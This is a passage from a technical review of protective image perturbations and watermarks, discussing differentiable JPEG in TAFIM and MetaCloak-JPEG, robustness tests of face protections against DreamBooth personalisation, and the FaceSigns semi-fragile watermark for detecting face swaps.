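where $f$ is the frozen manipulation model, $y$ the plain target image and $\Psi_q$ simulated JPEG at quality $q$. The last two terms keep the perturbations faint, and their gradients don't pass through the compression. If $\Psi_q$ were real JPEG without a substitute derivative, the network would learn only from the penalty on $\delta$ and would shrink its output towards zero.

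Without compression, the network came closer to the target colour than 100 steps of per-image optimisation at every perturbation strength tested. It took 10.66 milliseconds per picture, compared with 17.5 seconds. The two methods had different objectives, however. The per-image searches optimised only the distance to the target colour, while TAFIM's loss also penalised the size of the perturbation, which was one axis of the comparison. On the same objective, per-image optimisation could in principle always do at least as well as the network, because it could start from the network's output and improve it.

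Compression weakened the protection considerably when training had not included it. Protection from a network trained at quality 80 survived compression at that quality but failed at quality 30. Drawing the quality $q$ at random from 1 to 99 during training gave the best results at quality 30, and the protection also survived compression at quality 30 followed by quality 80. All of these tests used real JPEG. Aneja and colleagues reported the results as curves and example pictures, without exact values.

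They also compared four ways of handling the rounding step:

| Name in the paper | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | Cubic formula | Derivative of the cubic |
| Sin | Sine formula | Derivative of the sine |
| Soft | Real rounding | Derivative of the sine |
| Identity | No rounding | 1 |

The sine formula did best, and the soft version did almost as well. The identity in this comparison also removes rounding from the forward pass, so it is not a straight-through estimator. Without rounding, the simulated codec returns almost the original picture, so training with this version is close to training without compression.

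The cubic performs worse than the sine even though it is much closer to real rounding, possibly because its gradient is smaller on average. When the fractional parts of the coefficients are evenly spread, the sine's derivative averages 1, which is also real rounding's average response to a change. The cubic's derivative averages only 0.25, because most of its rise happens in a jump, which the derivative doesn't include.

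The sine and soft versions gave similar results, which suggests that the sine's inaccurate forward pass did little harm here. A watermark extractor can learn to read differences that exist only in the simulation, but TAFIM's manipulation model is frozen and cannot. The comparison covers only face reconstruction with pSp, so a different formula might work better with another model.

### MetaCloak-JPEG: straight-through rounding against personalisation

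In April 2026, Fardin and colleagues added straight-through JPEG to MetaCloak to protect faces from DreamBooth. Their system, MetaCloak-JPEG, runs 200 PGD steps per set of pictures instead of training a generator, and averages the gradient over four random transformations at each step. According to their table, 40% of the draws are JPEG alone, 30% are JPEG followed by a blur, flip or crop, and 15% use the opposite order. These add up to 85% of draws with JPEG, although the text gives about 70%.

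Compression starts mild, because Fardin and colleagues expected strong rounding to make the early gradients too noisy. At step $t$ of $N$, the program draws the quality factor between 95 and a lower limit of

$$95-45\min\left(1,\frac{2t}{N}\right)$$

This formula lowers the limit to 50 halfway through the run. In the run they describe, however, the limit was still 52 at step 190 of 200, as if the decrease had been spread over the whole run. If so, the perturbation had very little training near quality 50.

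The main result is a "JPEG survival rate" of 91.3%. If $\delta$ is the perturbation before compression and $\delta'$ the difference between the compressed protected picture and the compressed original, the rate is

$$\sqrt{\cos(\delta,\delta')\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{\lVert\delta'\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}\right)}$$

The square root makes the figure look better, since the product inside it is only 83%. More importantly, the formula measures whether the pixel changes survive, not whether they still disrupt the diffusion model.

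Their measurements of the diffusion model's denoising loss address that question more directly. A higher loss means the model is worse at removing noise from the picture. PhotoGuard, an earlier protection that targets the model's image encoder, serves as the comparison:

| JPEG quality | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak-JPEG | MetaCloak-JPEG minus unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.123 | 0.269 | 0.481 | 0.358 |
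| 90 | 0.238 | 0.215 | 0.304 | 0.065 |
| 75 | 0.185 | 0.171 | 0.303 | 0.118 |
| 50 | 0.241 | 0.194 | 0.339 | 0.098 |

MetaCloak-JPEG had a higher loss than PhotoGuard at all nine quality factors tested. However, its advantage over unprotected pictures fell by more than half at every quality below 100, although most of the perturbation may survive compression.

These results are also very noisy. Each is an average of eight random draws, with standard deviations of up to 0.18, and the loss on unprotected pictures rises and falls with no clear relation to quality. The test used only four faces, and the table still has a drafting note under it about filling in the exact numbers.

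Fardin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet tested whether a higher denoising loss stops DreamBooth from learning a face. Experiments by Park and colleagues suggest that it is a poor guide. They define the residual $r_p$ as the noise the model predicts for a protected picture minus the noise actually added, so the denoising loss is its squared length. They compared maximising this length with pushing the residual in one fixed direction, the average residual $r_t$ of a chosen target image:

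$$L_{\text{TRP}}=-\frac{\langle r_p,r_t\rangle}{\lVert r_t\rVert}$$

Minimising $L_{\text{TRP}}$ makes $r_p$ grow along $r_t$. The face score in this table is the share of generated pictures with a detectable face, multiplied by the similarity to the real person, so lower is better:

| Protection | Length of residual | Face score after personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 0.406 |
| Maximise the length | 57.4 | 0.346 |
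| Push towards the target | 52.1 | 0.069 |

Maximising the length roughly doubled the denoising loss but barely protected the faces. According to Park and colleagues, fine-tuning learns a consistent bias only if the errors point in a common direction across different pictures. MetaCloak-JPEG maximises the denoising loss without such a common direction, so its higher loss may provide little protection.

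It wrongly claims to be the first work to make perturbations robust to JPEG by using gradients through differentiable compression. Shin and Song did this for adversarial images in 2017, and TAFIM did it for face protection in 2021. *GAP-Diff* (Zhu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) had even done it against DreamBooth.

### Does the perturbation move to lower frequencies?

Fardin and colleagues argue that earlier protections concentrate on high frequencies because JPEG blocks their gradient, and that straight-through rounding lets the search find the frequencies that survive compression. This explanation doesn't apply to methods that leave JPEG out of the search. They optimise for the uncompressed picture, so JPEG doesn't block their gradient, and high frequencies are as usable as any others.

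The straight-through gradient doesn't show which frequencies survive compression either, because the quantisation table cancels out of its backward pass. The main difference from leaving JPEG out is that the program computes the diffusion model's gradient at the compressed picture, so the gradient depends on what remains of the perturbation.

A watermark extractor would make up for the missing information by learning to rely on frequencies that survive. MetaCloak-JPEG's stand-in for the attacker's model has almost no opportunity to learn this, because it gets one small update per step and the program then restores its old weights.

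The published spectrum of one perturbation shows energy at low and middle frequencies. Blur could be the cause, since it is among the random transformations and its exact derivative weakens high frequencies in the gradient. The diffusion model's sensitivity could also contribute. To separate these causes, Fardin and colleagues would need to compare straight-through JPEG with JPEG that blocks the gradient and with no JPEG. They leave this comparison to future work, so their frequency claim is untested.

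Other designs control the frequencies more directly. TAFIM's sine derivative depends on the quantisation table because it is small for coefficients that are small relative to their table entries. *FaceShield* (2025) applies a low-pass filter to the perturbation while updating it.

GAP-Diff trains a one-pass network through the HiDDeN mask, which removes high frequencies. Watermarking networks overfitted to this mask in the MBRS tests, but GAP-Diff's diffusion model can't adapt to it in the same way because the diffusion model is frozen. Zhu and colleagues exclude real JPEG from training because it would give zero gradients. Real JPEG batches would have no benefit here, since there is no extractor to train.

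GAP-Diff's mask worked reasonably well against real JPEG compression. After compression at quality 70 and DreamBooth training, 77.6% of the generated pictures had no detectable face, compared with 31.7% for MetaCloak and 5.3% without protection. All methods could change each pixel by up to 16/255, twice MetaCloak-JPEG's limit.

### Published protections after compression and regeneration

Tests from 2025 and 2026 generally find that published protections are fragile. Park and colleagues processed protected faces in several ways before personalising a model on them. This table uses the same face score as before, with lower scores meaning better protection:

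| Processing | No protection | PhotoGuard | Anti-DreamBooth | MetaCloak | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.308 | 0.321 | 0.070 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.399 | 0.338 | 0.123 |
| Halve the size and restore it | 0.415 | 0.404 | 0.366 | 0.339 | 0.176 |
| Blur | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.379 | 0.323 | 0.165 |
| Noise, then AI upscaling | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.409 | 0.413 | 0.411 |

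PhotoGuard strongly protected unprocessed images, but mild JPEG compression removed essentially all of that protection. MetaCloak, which optimises its perturbations through random transformations, lost little protection under ordinary processing, but it had protected the faces only modestly before processing.

PDM's training applies one of four options at random: no change, real JPEG with a straight-through gradient, resizing, or added noise. This step improved its score after JPEG from 0.209 to 0.123, where lower is better. It also improved the score on unprocessed pictures, from 0.100 to 0.070, so part of the gain is unrelated to surviving compression. Some of the rest may come from resizing, which removes fine detail and has an exact derivative. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the straight-through gradient.

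No method survived AI upscaling, in which a diffusion model redraws the noisy picture. Park and colleagues took this attack from Hönig and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that adversarial perturbations cannot reliably protect artists. PDM's training could include such regeneration, but it is not known whether that would help.

Protection also depends on which model the attacker uses. Park and colleagues made their perturbations with Stable Diffusion 1.5. When the attacker used the larger SDXL, the five earlier methods they tested gave no protection, and PDM reduced the face score only from 0.662 to 0.461.

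Park and colleagues compared these methods with their own, so their test isn't fully independent. The same is true of *PersGuard* (2025), which proposes modifying the image generator instead of the photographs. It found that four perturbation methods couldn't withstand the weight changes that personalisation causes. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) ran existing methods through a shared pipeline and found that their performance varied with perturbation strength and task. A result for faces at one pixel limit is therefore weak evidence about artworks or a stricter limit.

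### FaceSigns: a watermark that should break

Some watermarks should survive ordinary processing but disappear when someone alters the content, so that a missing watermark signals tampering. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2022), in *FaceSigns*, trained such a semi-fragile watermark to detect face swaps. Their embedder writes a 128-bit message $s$ into a 256 by 256 pixel portrait. The program then makes two versions of the marked portrait, one with a harmless transformation and one with simulated tampering. If the extractor reads $s_b$ from the harmless version and $s_m$ from the tampered one, the message loss is

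$$L_M=\lVert s-s_b\rVert_1-\lVert s-s_m\rVert_1$$

Gradient descent lowers $L_M$, so the plus sign trains the networks to reduce errors after harmless transformations, and the minus sign trains them to increase errors after tampering. Moving an operation from one group to the other would reverse its effect on the training of both networks.

The harmless transformations are blur, JPEG with the cubic formula at quality 40, 60 or 80, changes in saturation and contrast, shrinking and enlarging, and small shifts and rotations. Neekhara and colleagues didn't use real face swaps for the tampering, because they feared that the watermark would then break only under the face-swapping programs in its training data. Instead, they remove most of the watermark from the eyes, nose and lips:

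$$x_m=m\odot x_w+(1-m)\odot x$$

Here $x$ is the original portrait and $x_w$ the marked one. The mask $m$ is 1 outside these features and a small number inside them.

The derivative of $x_m$ with respect to $x_w$ is $m$, so the gradient of the tampering loss reaches the embedder mostly through pixels outside the eyes, nose and lips. This loss trains the embedder to make the message unreadable from those pixels alone. The other loss trains it to make the message readable by the extractor when the whole face carries the watermark. Together, the two losses favour a message that depends on the facial features, which a face swap replaces.

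Neekhara and colleagues also trained one version with no transformations and another with only the harmless ones. They tested all three on real face-swapping programs that were not in the training data. The table gives the share of bits read correctly:

| Training | No change | JPEG, quality 50 | SimSwap | FSFT | FaceSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformations | 99.96% | 50.07% | 51.04% | 52.00% | 51.36% |
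| Harmless only | 99.96% | 97.26% | 97.29% | 89.76% | 68.99% |
| Harmless and tampering | 99.68% | 98.38% | 64.93% | 52.21% | 31.77% |

A watermark trained without transformations survives Instagram-style colour filters, with at least 98% of the bits read correctly, but breaks under both JPEG at quality 50 and face swaps. Training on harmless transformations alone produces a watermark that also survives SimSwap almost perfectly, so a face swap could pass as authentic. Adding the tampering loss removes most of this unwanted robustness while reducing accuracy under JPEG only slightly. The complete system, using a threshold on the number of correct bits, separated face swaps from harmless edits with an AUC of 0.996, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

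The 31.77% bit accuracy for FaceSwap is well below the 50% expected from guessing, because the loss is lowest when the extractor gets every bit of a tampered portrait wrong. Someone who reversed the extracted bits would get about 68% of them right, so the watermark has not disappeared. This doesn't matter for a detector that only counts correct bits, but a loss that aimed for 50% would come closer to erasing the watermark.

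The simulated tampering also limits what FaceSigns can be expected to detect. A new background or hairstyle could leave the watermark on the eyes, nose and lips intact, and the training does not penalise a readable message in that case. Sunglasses or a sticker over the mouth, however, would resemble the training mask and might cause a false alarm. Neekhara and colleagues tested neither case. Whether a watermark should survive an edit also depends on its purpose. VINE's training rewards a message that survives an AI edit, while a system for detecting altered photographs would need to penalise one.
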